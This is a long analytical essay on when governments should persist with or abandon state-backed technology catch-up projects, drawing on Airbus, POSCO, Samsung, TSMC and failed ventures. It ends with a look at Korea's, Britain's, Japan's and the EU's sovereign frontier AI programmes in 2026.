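Most of the projects described so far ended badly, but some catch-up projects succeeded after years in which a reasonable reviewer might have closed them. The best known include the European aircraft maker Airbus, the South Korean steelmaker POSCO, Samsung's memory-chip business and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anyone who studied only the failures would conclude that governments should quit sooner, because stopping a failed project earlier nearly always saves money.

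### Airbus without customers

Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a wide-bodied airliner, the A300. The designers soon cut it from about 300 seats to between 225 and 250 because Air France and Lufthansa wanted a smaller aircraft. At that size it could use a cheaper American engine instead of one from Rolls-Royce, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025).

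Britain left the Airbus programme in April 1969. Airbus (2022) attributes this partly to Rolls-Royce, which was busy with an engine for Lockheed and did not want to develop another. Tony Benn told the House of Commons that he was not satisfied about the market, the development costs or the chance of recovering them. He said the greatest disaster would be to "abandon economic criteria in the investment of public money in advanced technology" (Hansard, 1969), but five years later he was fighting to save Concorde.

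Benn's doubts about the A300 looked justified for most of the next decade. The aircraft entered service in May 1974, but from December 1975 Airbus sold almost nothing for eighteen months. Finished aircraft stood unsold in Toulouse, production fell to one every two months, and some people wanted to stop it, according to Airbus' *Champagne and drought*. *The Present Environment*, a review of the industry by the American National Academies, observed that no American company could have survived for five years with only ten orders, as Airbus had.

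In 1976 the A300's sales looked much like Concorde's, but the A300 cost less to fly. Concorde cost more to operate than ordinary jets, whereas by Airbus's own figures the A300 cost 20 per cent less per trip than the three-engined American jets it competed with. The rise in oil prices after 1973 made that saving more valuable. Korean Air Lines, which had no duty to support European industry, had ordered four in 1974. The A300 also had no close competitor until Boeing delivered its 767 in 1982. These were good reasons to think airlines might still buy it, and most of the development money was already spent.

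Airbus then ran the kind of test that the stopping rule favours, one that cost little and whose result was decided by a customer who was free to say no. Its salespeople had concluded that they would need a heavy discount to get into the American market, according to *No Sir, It's an American Aircraft*. In 1977 they lent four A300s to Eastern Airlines for six months, for a dollar, and agreed that Eastern could hand them back. Eastern found the planes even cheaper to run than it had expected and ordered 23 in March 1978. By the end of the decade Airbus had 133 firm orders, according to Airbus' *Technology leaders*.

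Whether the aircraft was worth the money is less clear. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, noted that Airbus had lost money consistently since its founding. They added that the losses alone proved little because every new aircraft loses money at first, but most observers agreed with Boeing that no commercial company would have developed the A300. Aviation Week's *The Airbus A300 Legacy, 50 Years After First Flight* says the aircraft was not a financial success.

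Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, according to American Compass (2023), an advocacy group that favours industrial policy. The German government was still protecting the German partner against a weak dollar, which the economist Gernot Klepper estimated cost about DM 240 million that year. The sponsors had lent development money that Airbus repaid only as aircraft sold, and this launch aid had passed $22 billion by 2018.

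The A300 therefore probably never repaid its cost, as a sceptic in 1976 might have predicted, but Airbus went on to succeed. It applied what it had learned to the A310 and then to the smaller A320, which became the most popular airliner family in history. In 2019 Airbus delivered 863 aircraft and Boeing delivered 345, according to *Perfidious Albion?*, although regulators had grounded Boeing's best-selling model for most of that year. In *National and European Champions*, Seabright reports a simulation in which the public investment earned a comfortable return, but most of the gain came at the expense of Boeing's profits, and airline passengers benefited only modestly.

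The British exit also looks better in hindsight than its reputation suggests. Britain returned in January 1979 with a 20 per cent stake and a reported £50 million loan, having missed the worst decade. The British firm Hawker Siddeley had meanwhile continued to design and build the wings. Leaving and coming back was cheap because France and West Germany had kept paying in between. If they had also left in 1969, Britain would have had no programme to rejoin.

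### POSCO and the World Bank

South Korea had little iron ore, capital or experience of large-scale steelmaking when it decided in the 1960s to build an integrated mill, which turns ore into finished steel on a single site. The Korea Times (2011) reports that the World Bank and others thought even an early plan for 300,000 tons a year was too ambitious. They doubted that Koreans could master the technology or would buy enough steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country to concentrate on machinery instead, and the US Export-Import Bank refused a loan. *Against Comparative Advantage*, which tells this story to argue for national AI models, concedes that the World Bank "made a compelling case".

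President Park Chung-hee's government turned to Japan. It used $73.7 million that Japan had agreed to pay when the two countries restored relations, plus a $50 million Japanese export credit. Three Japanese steelmakers supplied the technology. Japan's Institute of Developing Economies dates the first stage to July 1973, with a capacity of about a million tons a year. The second, third and fourth stages followed in 1976, 1978 and 1981, raising capacity to 8.5 million tons a year.

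By 1973 the government had built only about an eighth of POSCO's eventual capacity, and it could see how each stage ran before paying for all the later ones. This mattered because a mill built with cheap foreign money, in a protected home market, had arguably not yet proved anything. Steel also has a world price, so anyone could compare POSCO's costs with those of Japanese mills. In 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world, and by 1985 its costs were lower than Nippon Steel's. State loans may have made those costs look better than they were, but customers benefited too, because POSCO came to sell steel to Korean shipbuilders and carmakers for 10 to 20 per cent less than imports.

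The World Bank wrongly treated Korea's weaknesses as permanent, though the same judgment would have been right about many other steel mills in poor countries. POSCO also benefited because steelmaking changed slowly and the leading firms were willing to sell it their methods and train its staff. Builders of airliners and chips usually lack these advantages.

### Samsung and TSMC

Memory chips changed much faster. Samsung announced in 1983 that it would mass-produce DRAM chips, and licensed its first design from Micron. Prices collapsed within two years. Intel, which had created much of the market, left it in 1985, and Samsung lost money on chips until about 1987. A sceptic could have argued that Samsung should follow Intel out of the market, since South Korea had almost no chip industry.

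Among the successes, the best evidence of progress was Samsung's shrinking lag behind the leaders. Its first memory chip was several years behind theirs, and the gap narrowed with each new generation. For a catch-up project, this is a better measure than profit because a shrinking gap shows that the project is advancing faster than the leaders. Samsung was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up memory prices just as its factories were ready. By the early 1990s, it was the world's largest maker of DRAM. The Korean state helped with cheap credit and joint research, but Samsung's other businesses covered much of the loss.

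TSMC began in 1987 by manufacturing chips that other companies had designed, a business that barely existed at the time. Taiwan's government supplied almost half the capital, the Dutch company Philips more than a quarter, and Taiwanese firms the rest, some of them only after ministers pressured them. TSMC's technology was well behind the frontier. Anyone familiar with Rapidus would have seen all of these as warning signs.

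TSMC started with older processes and did not promise to reach the frontier at once. Its first customers were chip designers that had no factories and would otherwise have depended on a competitor's spare capacity. Intel inspected the plant and began sending it work within about two years, and investors learned far more from that than from the list of shareholders. TSMC went public in 1994.

All four successful projects bought technology from companies that were ahead of them. Airbus used American engines, POSCO learned from Japanese steelmakers, Samsung from Micron, and TSMC from Philips. This cannot fully explain their success, since Rapidus also licensed its process from IBM and COMAC also buys Western engines. A stronger similarity is that all four could show, before they made much money, how they compared with the leading companies on something customers cared about. ICOT did not regularly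 make that comparison.

Seabright thinks airliners are unusually well suited to long-term public funding. Development costs are huge, unit costs fall steeply with output, and airlines want much the same thing for decades, which is to carry a given number of people a given distance cheaply. A soft budget constraint can therefore help a newcomer stay in the market long enough to become efficient. Works in Progress similarly argues that governments do better where innovation is slow. Steel fits this pattern well, but memory chips do not, and in that case a private company was risking a lot of its own money.

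### Help in exchange for exports

In *Asia's Next Giant*, Amsden (1989) argues that South Korea got more from its subsidies than other countries did because it demanded results in return. Amsden argued that the government had deliberately got prices "wrong", contrary to the usual account that Korea grew because the government let markets work. It lent to large business groups at interest rates below inflation and protected them from imports. Governments in India and Turkey did much the same, but Amsden thought they mostly gave the money away. In Korea, a firm that enjoyed a protected market at home also had to sell abroad.

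Exports are a good condition for continued state funding because the ministry cannot easily fake them. A government can order a state airline to buy an aircraft or persuade a carmaker to buy chips, but it has little power over a customer in another country. Officials also see foreign sales every month, so they do not have to wait ten years to find out whether the product succeeded.

A protected firm can meet this condition by overcharging its customers at home and using the profit to sell abroad at a loss. Its exports would then rise without the firm getting any nearer the frontier. Officials therefore need to check costs as well as export volumes, and be willing to withdraw the help. Amsden attributes Korea's willingness to a capable civil service, military rule, a shortage of raw materials and a student movement that kept the government honest. Few other governments could deliberately create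 that combination.

More recent evidence supports part of this account. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) compares industries before, during and after Korea's drive into heavy industry and chemicals from 1973 to 1979, and finds that the policy expanded the targeted industries and improved their position against foreign competitors. This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that discipline was the reason, because the targeted industries received the loans, the protection and the pressure to export at the same time.

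### Letting losers go

The economist Dani Rodrik argues that a government does not need to be good at picking winners if it is good at letting losers go. Suppose, for example, that a government starts ten projects that each cost 1 to try out and 4 more to finish. Two will be worth 20 each when complete, and the other eight only 1 each. If the government finishes all ten, it spends 50 to get 48. If it drops the eight losers after the trial, it spends 18 to get 40, a gain of 22.

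Picking better projects would help less than dropping the losers. With three winners instead of two, a government that still finished every project would gain 17. But officials might also drop a winner by mistake. If they dropped one of the two winners along with the eight losers, the gain would fall from 22 to 6. Closing Airbus in 1976 would have been a mistake of that kind.

Seabright reviewed the evidence in 2005 and largely agreed with Rodrik. He knew of no rigorous evidence that company executives choose projects better than politicians do, but markets were much better at ending the ones that failed. In British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992, about half the growth in output per worker came from more productive plants replacing less productive ones. But those figures cover thousands of ordinary factories, and Rodrik's advice is much easier to follow with ten small projects than with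 one national champion.

A programme's supporters may also be reluctant to let individual projects fail, because opponents will cite each failure against the whole programme. This point comes from *R&D Boondoggle*, published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes such spending. Opponents do cite failures this way, so the fear is reasonable. A minister who wants permission to drop failing projects probably has to announce at the start how many failures to expect.

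### Thirty projects stopped during construction

In *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard*, Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2023) studied why 30 infrastructure projects, most of them costing more than a billion dollars, were permanently cancelled after construction began. They used public documents and press reports to sort the causes into six groups. Social and political causes, such as local protest or a hostile new government, were the most prevalent in 17 of the 30 projects. Financial distress came second, in 11 by their count. Technology was never the main cause and appeared in only two projects.

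Governments nearly always made the final decision, even when the trouble had started outside government. Austria and Italy each gave up a nuclear power station after a referendum. Most of the projects declined gradually, but some ended suddenly after an outside shock. For example, Total left a $20 billion gas project in Mozambique after militants attacked a nearby town.

The study is useful because so few people have examined cancelled projects, but its ranking of causes is fragile. Eighteen of the 30 projects were nuclear power plants, and 14 of those were in the United States, where most of the cancellations came within about a decade. The ranking may therefore reflect one industry's troubles in one period. The categories are also very broad. The published list names up to three causes for each project, and a social or political one appears for all 30, so it cannot explain why some projects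 stopped sooner than others.

Juarez Cornelio and colleagues did not include completed projects for comparison either. Plenty of power stations and pipelines opened despite protests and overspending. The researchers cite a review of 318 large projects in which 65 per cent performed worse than expected, so trouble is common and cancellation is rare. Without knowing how often completed projects met the same opposition, nobody can say how much opposition raised the chance of stopping. The researchers also left out projects that stopped and later resumed, which would exclude the K computer, CEITEC and the Edinburgh supercomputer.

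The finding about technology needs particular care because a catch-up project, unlike a gas pipeline, can become obsolete when a foreign company builds something better, as happened to the Fifth Generation machines. An official filling in a form might record that as a market failure or a shortage of money, even though the cause was technical progress abroad.

### Six American programmes

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues studied six attempts by the US government to develop technology for commercial use. They judged four to be failures: the supersonic airliner, the space shuttle, the Clinch River experimental reactor and a programme to make synthetic fuel from coal. A solar power programme made real progress, but the government cut it back severely. Only a communications satellite programme clearly repaid its cost, and the government ended that one too.

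Cohen and colleagues blamed politics for both kinds of mistake. Members of Congress treat technology programmes like other spending, as a way to reward their constituents. A large demonstration plant has contractors and workers in many districts, who will defend it even after it stops making economic sense. Research that employs a few hundred scientists has hardly any defenders, however promising it is. The biggest projects can therefore keep their funding longest, nearly the reverse of what Rodrik recommends.

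Six programmes are too few to show how often this happens, and the authors chose large and controversial ones. But the satellite and solar panel programmes are evidence that governments do stop projects, and that they sometimes stop the wrong ones.

### The cases side by side

The table lists nineteen exits from state-backed projects, followed by the four successes. Three cases are new and come from Works in Progress. The VFW-614 was a small German-Dutch jet that found few buyers, Unidata was an attempt by French, German and Dutch companies to build computers to rival IBM's, and Quaero was a Franco-German search engine. Rapidus and the C919 are missing because they are still under way. The sums are not comparable, since some are totals, some are losses and some are only promises. A dash means there is no figure or nothing to report.

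| Project | Sponsor | Years | Money | Who could stop it | What ended it | Revived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | Britain, France | 1962–74 | £1,065m on development by 1973 | The two governments | No buyers; agreement to stop at sixteen | No |
| US supersonic airliner | United States | 1963–71 | – | Congress | Congress refused more money | No |
| Britain's part in Airbus | Britain | 1967–69 | – | Cabinet | Doubts about sales and costs | Yes, 1979 |
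| YS-11 | Japan | 1964–73 | ¥36bn deficit | State, as main owner | Losses on production | No |
| VFW-614 | West Germany, Netherlands | to 1977 | – | Sponsoring governments | Few buyers; end of state aid | No |
| N-250 | Indonesia | to 1998 | – | IMF, through its loan | IMF conditions | No |
| SpaceJet | Mitsubishi, with state aid | 2008–23 | ¥1tn, about ¥50bn of it public | Mitsubishi | Certification costs and a weak market | No |
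| Unidata | French, German and Dutch firms | 1973–75 | – | Any partner | Quarrels between partners | No |
| Fifth Generation | Japan | 1982–95 | ¥57bn | MITI | Fixed term | No |
| Strategic Computing | United States | 1983–93 | $1bn | Defense Department | Change of goal, then end of term | No |
| Suprenum | West Germany | 1985–90 | $100m | Federal government | End of state aid | No |
| Quaero | France, Germany | 2005–13 | – | Either government | National split, then closure | No |
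| Inmos | Britain | 1978–84 | £65m of equity | Government | Sale | No |
| Elpida | Japan | 2009–12 | ¥30bn of shares | Lenders | Refusal to refinance | No |
| HSMC | Wuhan district | 2017–21 | 15bn yuan | District government | Money ran out | No |
| CEITEC | Brazil | 2008–20 | R$800m | President | New president ordered liquidation | Yes, 2023 |
| Magdeburg factories | Germany, Intel | 2022–25 | Nearly €10bn promised, none paid | Intel | Intel's losses | No |
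| K computer | Japan | 2006–09 | Over ¥50bn by 2009 | Ministers | New government's review | Yes, 2009 |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Britain | 2023–24 | £800m planned | Ministers | New government short of money | Yes, 2025 |
| *Airbus* | France, West Germany, later others | from 1970 | About $5bn by the mid-1980s | Sponsoring governments | – | – |
| *POSCO* | South Korea | from 1968 | $124m from Japan for the first stage | Government | – | – |
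| *Samsung memory chips* | Samsung, with state help | from 1983 | – | Samsung | – | – |
| *TSMC* | Taiwan, Philips, local firms | from 1987 | – | Its main shareholders | – | – |

Changes of government rarely ended a project for good. New governments cancelled CEITEC, the K computer and the Edinburgh machine, and all three came back. Concorde survived three changes of government in ten years. Thatcher's ministers did get rid of Inmos permanently, but they did it by selling the company, so a later government that wanted it would have had to buy it back.

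A fiscal crisis ends a failing project if the sponsor cannot pay for it. Indonesia needed the IMF's money, and the district in Wuhan had run out of its own. Britain was short of money in 1964 and 2024 but could still pay, and both times it eventually did. A government that can borrow can nearly always afford one more year of one project, so a tight budget tends to lead to postponement rather than cancellation.

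Projects often survive the loss of a partner. France and West Germany continued the A300 after Britain left, and Fujitsu built the K computer after NEC and Hitachi withdrew. But the Magdeburg project ended because Intel was supplying the technology and most of the money, and nobody could replace it. Unidata broke up because each partner still had its own computers to promote.

No outside test ended a project by itself. Regulators never told Mitsubishi to give up, and airlines could only decline to order Concorde. Funders got bad news from these tests, and the result depended on whether they cared. For example, the YS-11's mostly state-owned maker tolerated losses for years.

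Fixed terms led to the quietest endings. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing both ran their full terms and nobody revived either, although MITI was soon running a similar programme.

The most promising pattern is that no government revived a project after a funder that did not answer to the sponsoring ministry ended it. Congress, the IMF, Intel, Mitsubishi and Elpida's lenders could all refuse to pay, and they ended five of the nineteen projects. Japan has since announced another airliner, but it has not gone back to SpaceJet.

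The successes are a strong argument against always giving an independent funder the power to stop a project. The Export-Import Bank was such a funder, and it refused to lend to POSCO. A commercial lender would very probably have closed Airbus in 1976. An independent funder protects the public from failures like Concorde but occasionally stops a project like Airbus that would have succeeded, so the right choice depends on how many of each there are.

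Korea's export condition partly solves the problem of lock-in, because the state can fund a project for longer than a bank would while foreign customers determine whether that support is reasonable. Airbus arrived at something similar when it leased aircraft to Eastern Air Lines, but only after several years of building aircraft that few airlines wanted.

### How much nineteen cases can prove

None of the five projects that independent funders stopped was revived, but this could easily be luck. If the four revivals were spread at random among the nineteen exits, there would be about a one in four chance that none fell among those five.

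The evidence that new governments make reversible cancellations is numerically stronger, but two of the three cases are supercomputers, which are cheap to restore. It is also easy to find a pattern in a table this small after the results are in. Several entries rest on judgement, and a different author might attribute the end of SpaceJet to the market or to Mitsubishi's own mistakes.

The larger problem is selection bias. The cases were chosen because they are famous, well documented or good illustrations, and nine of the nineteen come from Britain or Japan. Projects that stopped early and cheaply leave few records, so governments may be better at quitting than the table suggests. The table also leaves out companies that narrowed the gap for a few years and then failed, and there may have been several of these for each success like Samsung. If so, a narrowing gap is a much weaker reason to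 continue than it appears.

The table therefore cannot show the share of catch-up projects that fail, the chance that a particular one will be cancelled, or the effect of adding an outside test. Estimating those would require following every project that a ministry such as MITI approved in a given decade, including forgotten ones, until it ended.

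## National frontier AI projects and their exits in 2026

Since 2023, several governments have started projects that aim at or near the AI frontier. Those still running at least avoid the worst bias in the table of exits, because they cannot have been chosen for how they ended. South Korea has gone furthest and has already changed course once.

Headline sums are a poor guide to how hard a government is trying, because they combine very different purchases. Jun (2026) reports in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* that the Korean government proposed 21.3 trillion won for chips, data centres and "physical AI", meaning AI for robots and factory machines. It proposed 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion, for a frontier model.

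Governments can exit some AI investments more easily than others. A data centre can run another developer's model if the national one performs poorly, and a government with small stakes in forty start-ups can let most of them fail. But a government cannot recover the money it spent training a model that rivals have overtaken.

### Five teams, two places

South Korea's science ministry began with a knockout contest between five teams, chosen in August 2025 and led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It promised a total of 530 billion won for chips, data and staff, and planned to drop about one team every six months until two were left.

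Korea's sovereign model project aimed for about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Unlike the inference speed that MITI fixed for its Fifth Generation machine, this target rises as the leading models improve. If the best foreign model scores 60 on a test, the Korean model needs 57. If the best score rises to 90 a year later, the Korean model needs 85.5, so a team that had scored 57 would have to raise its score by half to stay on target.

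A percentage target can also make a project that is falling behind look more competitive than it is. Once the leaders score 98 on an old test, a score of 93 is enough to pass, and a model that is a year out of date may reach it. The target therefore meant little unless the ministry kept switching to harder tests.

The first cut in South Korea's project came in January 2026 and removed two teams instead of one. NC AI had scored too low. Naver, one of the country's biggest technology companies, was removed because it had used a ready-made image-reading component from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry wanted models that Koreans had built themselves. The ministry then reopened one place, which the start-up Motif Technologies won. By October, only LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remained.

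Few of the projects in earlier decades had reviews this tough. But the contest ranked Korean teams against one another, so two would win however far they were behind their American and Chinese competitors. The ministry could have used the 95 per cent target to decide whether to continue at all, if it had said in advance what would happen if no team met the target.

### Claude Mythos and a second programme

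In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Ryu Je-myung, Korea's second vice minister for science, later said that the government and domestic companies agreed the race had entered a completely different phase. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the ministry asked the contestants what to do, and they replied that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources instead of holding a contest. The companies had a stake in this answer because they might receive ten times as many chips, but they were probably right that splitting a small supply between rivals would leave all of them short.

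The ministry responded with a separate frontier programme, which would start in March 2027 and buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs. Each of the contest's two winners was to get 1,000 GPUs for the year. The September budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for the GPUs, 800 billion won for training data and 25 billion won for training specialists, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). That comes to about $285,000 per GPU, which presumably also covers servers, networking and other costs.

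The state would invest in exchange for shares, so that the public could receive part of any profit, and companies would have to match its investment. At a parliamentary audit on 23 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the whole project at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*).

If companies invest the 11 trillion voluntarily, Korea will have a much better check on the project than Japan has on Rapidus. But Park also asked whether the ministry would pressure companies to invest. Such pressure would make their investment as weak a signal as that of Rapidus's shareholders.

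Appearances were another reason for choosing shares over grants. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the audit that he had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. He decided to hold a new open competition instead because handing 10,000 GPUs to companies chosen for a smaller prize would look like favouritism. He had particular reason to be careful because he had run LG AI Research before becoming minister.

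The programme is poorly documented for its size. On 2 July the ministry said that reports of 5 trillion won and 10,000 GPUs were premature, according to 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요* (2026). Two months later the budget contained almost exactly those figures. Bae said on 6 October that he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the president's office and finance officials, but that some of the minutes had not been written up (서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*). Park complained that the budget rested on a three-page document (송 (2026), *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*). As an opposition politician, Park has a motive to criticise the programme, but British officials did leave a far better record of their doubts about Concorde.

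### Scrapped, continued or renamed?

Bae has repeatedly denied that the ministry is scrapping the first project. The third round is going ahead, with two winners due in February 2027, although Ryu had said they would be chosen by the end of 2026. Each winner will still get 1,000 GPUs, and can then choose whether to join the frontier programme or adapt its models for particular industries.

The funding remains, but the goal has changed. The ministry now wants the contest's models to come closer to the open-weight models used worldwide, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ryu said the work would shift towards industrial and practical uses. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that developing a frontier model had itself been the purpose of the first project.

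The ministry is therefore well on the way to abandoning the contest's original goal while still funding the contest. South Korea retains the ambition but now pursues it through a programme with roughly nine times the budget. MITI did something similar when it followed its logic machines with a ten-year programme that included neural networks. The Korean ministry changed course much sooner, after about a year, and should be able to reuse most of what its teams learned.

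Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that it is worth having both programmes. Lee argues that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will want its model rather than the contest winners'. Choi warned against paying twice for the same training data and suggested upgrading existing models instead. The ministry replies that the two programmes serve different needs, with the frontier programme aimed at national security and hard scientific problems.

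That could be true. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes may prefer a small, cheap model to the best one in the world. But that is a reason to let hospitals choose, and foreign open-weight models can also do this work. The duplication is also fairly cheap, because the two winners' 2,000 GPUs are a fifth of what the frontier programme will buy. Ending the contest a few months before its final would save little and would break a promise to three companies that Korea may need as partners.

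The eliminations may have done more harm. Ryu said that the contest had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated" and stirred up controversy. A company that loses a public contest may find it harder to win customers and staff, and the best companies may stay away next time. Yet being able to eliminate companies also made the contest better than most catch-up projects, because the ministry could drop Naver and still have a programme. The frontier programme will lose that advantage if the ministry puts all its chips and money into a single company.

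### What the National Assembly approved

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The science ministry kept the 9.4 trillion won it had requested for AI, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and specialists to build a top-level model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*. The 4.6 trillion appears to be the frontier programme's 4.7 trillion, rounded differently.

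The money comes through a new Future Fund, which the government is filling with unexpected tax revenue from the chip boom. The fund was the main dispute in the budget. The opposition wanted to use the windfall to repay debt, and the parties agreed to cut the fund's projects for the year from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The ministry's AI total did not change. The Assembly also limited ministers to altering 20 per cent of the fund's spending without its approval, instead of the 30 per cent they had wanted, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

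Most of the frontier programme's known cost falls in its first year, so the yearly budget vote is a weaker chance to stop it than it seems. When the Assembly next votes on a budget, in December 2027, the ministry may already have paid for the GPUs and the data. Lawmakers will then be deciding whether to keep running machines they own, and will be told, correctly, that the remaining cost is small. The vote they have just taken is therefore the important one, and they had little information to base it on. Six weeks before it, the minister had still not decided whether to set up a special company. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies did not know how the ministry would choose them or on what terms.

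The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party objected to the procedure. Its floor leader said that committee scrutiny of the fund had effectively stopped and that disputed items went to a small group that keeps no transcript (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*).

Bae has also begun to talk like the Japanese ministers who support Rapidus. He said at the October audit that failure could seriously affect the national economy and that he would make sure the programme succeeded. This suggests that the government might keep supporting the programme even if it were failing, which may reassure matching investors but should worry the Assembly.

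If the project stopped, its GPUs could still be put to other uses, because they are general-purpose machines, unlike ICOT's inference processors. Korean universities and small companies say they are short of GPUs, and Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, has already asked the ministry to reserve some for them. But the chips lose value quickly, so their salvage value is highest at the start of the project, when ministers are least likely to want to stop.

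Ko also wants the government to be the first customer for Korean AI services, because young companies struggle to sell without past sales to point to. The government has already set aside 250 billion won for a free chatbot service that uses Korean models and could handle 10 million people a day. Like the state airlines' orders for the C919, use of the service will not show that anybody would choose Korean models over foreign ones, unless people can get both on equal terms and officials publish how many users return.

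### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

*Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (Korea Herald, 2026) reports that Bae's main argument for a Korean frontier model is that the country might otherwise become subordinate to others. In June 2026, the United States gave supporters of this argument a real example.

Export controls allow the US Commerce Department to require a licence before American companies supply certain goods or technology to foreigners. In AI, the department had used them mostly on chips. On 12 June it used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary scheme in which companies show the government their best models before release, and had stated that it did not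 require licensing. An October analysis published by Lawfare, a site about national security law, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

Before June, governments that feared losing access to American models could only imagine how it might happen, and they usually pictured a dispute with Washington. In June, customers lost access because of a dispute between the American government and an American company, though they had no quarrel with either.

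The withdrawal did more to help governments defend the sovereign AI plans they already had than to create new projects. Park told the audit that the science ministry had sent finance officials its draft frontier budget on 29 May, two weeks before the order. In Britain, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had already pledged £400 million for sovereign computing power by 8 June.

It also damaged the best-known argument on the other side. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, had argued in January that full self-sufficiency is too expensive for most countries and that they should secure access to the best foreign models instead. The institute's largest donor co-founded Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments, but the argument about cost is sound. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity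 and China 15 per cent. The paper could not offer a way to make access secure if the supplier's own government can withdraw it overnight.

A government doesn't have to build a frontier model to have a fallback during a nineteen-day interruption. It can download a good open-weight model and run it on computers in its own country, and nobody can withdraw a copy it already has. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, accepts that this gives a business a good deal of control, but thinks a strategic dependency remains if the most capable models are all foreign. He is right if the gap between the best model and the fallback matters for the job. It may matter a lot for finding flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does, but it probably doesn't for most office work.

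A Korean frontier model would not remove the dependency on the United States either, because Korea plans to train it on American-designed chips that the same Commerce Department can refuse to license. China's C919 airliner has the same problem with its engines. Chips already delivered would keep working after a ban, so an embargo would hurt the next Korean model. Losing access to a model on someone else's servers, as happened in June, stops people's work the same day.

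### Britain buys stakes

Britain has no project to build a national frontier model. Its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in start-ups, usually for £1 million to £10 million, and offers each up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers. A thousand GPUs would use up that allowance in six weeks, and Korea's 10,000 in about four days. The fund's *Backing British AI Startups* lists among its priorities new kinds of model that do not need a tech giant's budget.

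Britain's sovereign AI fund is much easier to exit than a national champion. It could make fifty investments of £10 million, and if forty failed, officials could stop supporting them one at a time without ending the whole programme. Of these programmes, it comes closest to following Rodrik's advice to let losers go. It is hard to say this early whether the fund will be that strict. A minister may also find it awkward to let a company backed by "sovereign" money sell itself to an American buyer, as many successful British start-ups do.

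Most of the rest of Britain's money is for equipment. A £1.1 billion sovereignty plan includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and chips. The plan followed a warning from MPs that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. Ministers can still cancel such machines, as they cancelled one at Edinburgh in 2024, but researchers will use them no matter which company's model is best.

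In June the private London start-up Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model and plans to train on the public Isambard-AI supercomputer. According to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026), BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others signed memorandums of understanding to help shape it. Like the airlines' reservations for Concorde, these memorandums do not guarantee sales. If no one signs a contract to buy, Cosine's investors will bear most of the loss.

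### Japan, Europe, India and the Gulf

Japan's industry ministry has subsidised computing time for domestic developers since 2024 through a scheme called GENIAC, which selects them in rounds. In December 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper reported a much larger plan to give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company backed by SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and others. The goal was a trillion-parameter model that manufacturers could adapt for robots. This is a weaker target than Korea's 95 per cent, because the number of parameters measures a model's size, not its quality. The arrangement also resembles Rapidus in that it involves one company, one ministry and a group of large firms that may find it hard to refuse.

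The European Union is mainly paying for computers. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, ten times as many as Korea bought. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest that year but postponed the formal competition into 2026. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host countries at least match it. If each side pays 17 per cent, private investors have to cover about two thirds. Intel's share at Magdeburg was roughly the same, and that was enough for Intel to end the project. The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative also offers the winner of a competition time on public supercomputers to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters.

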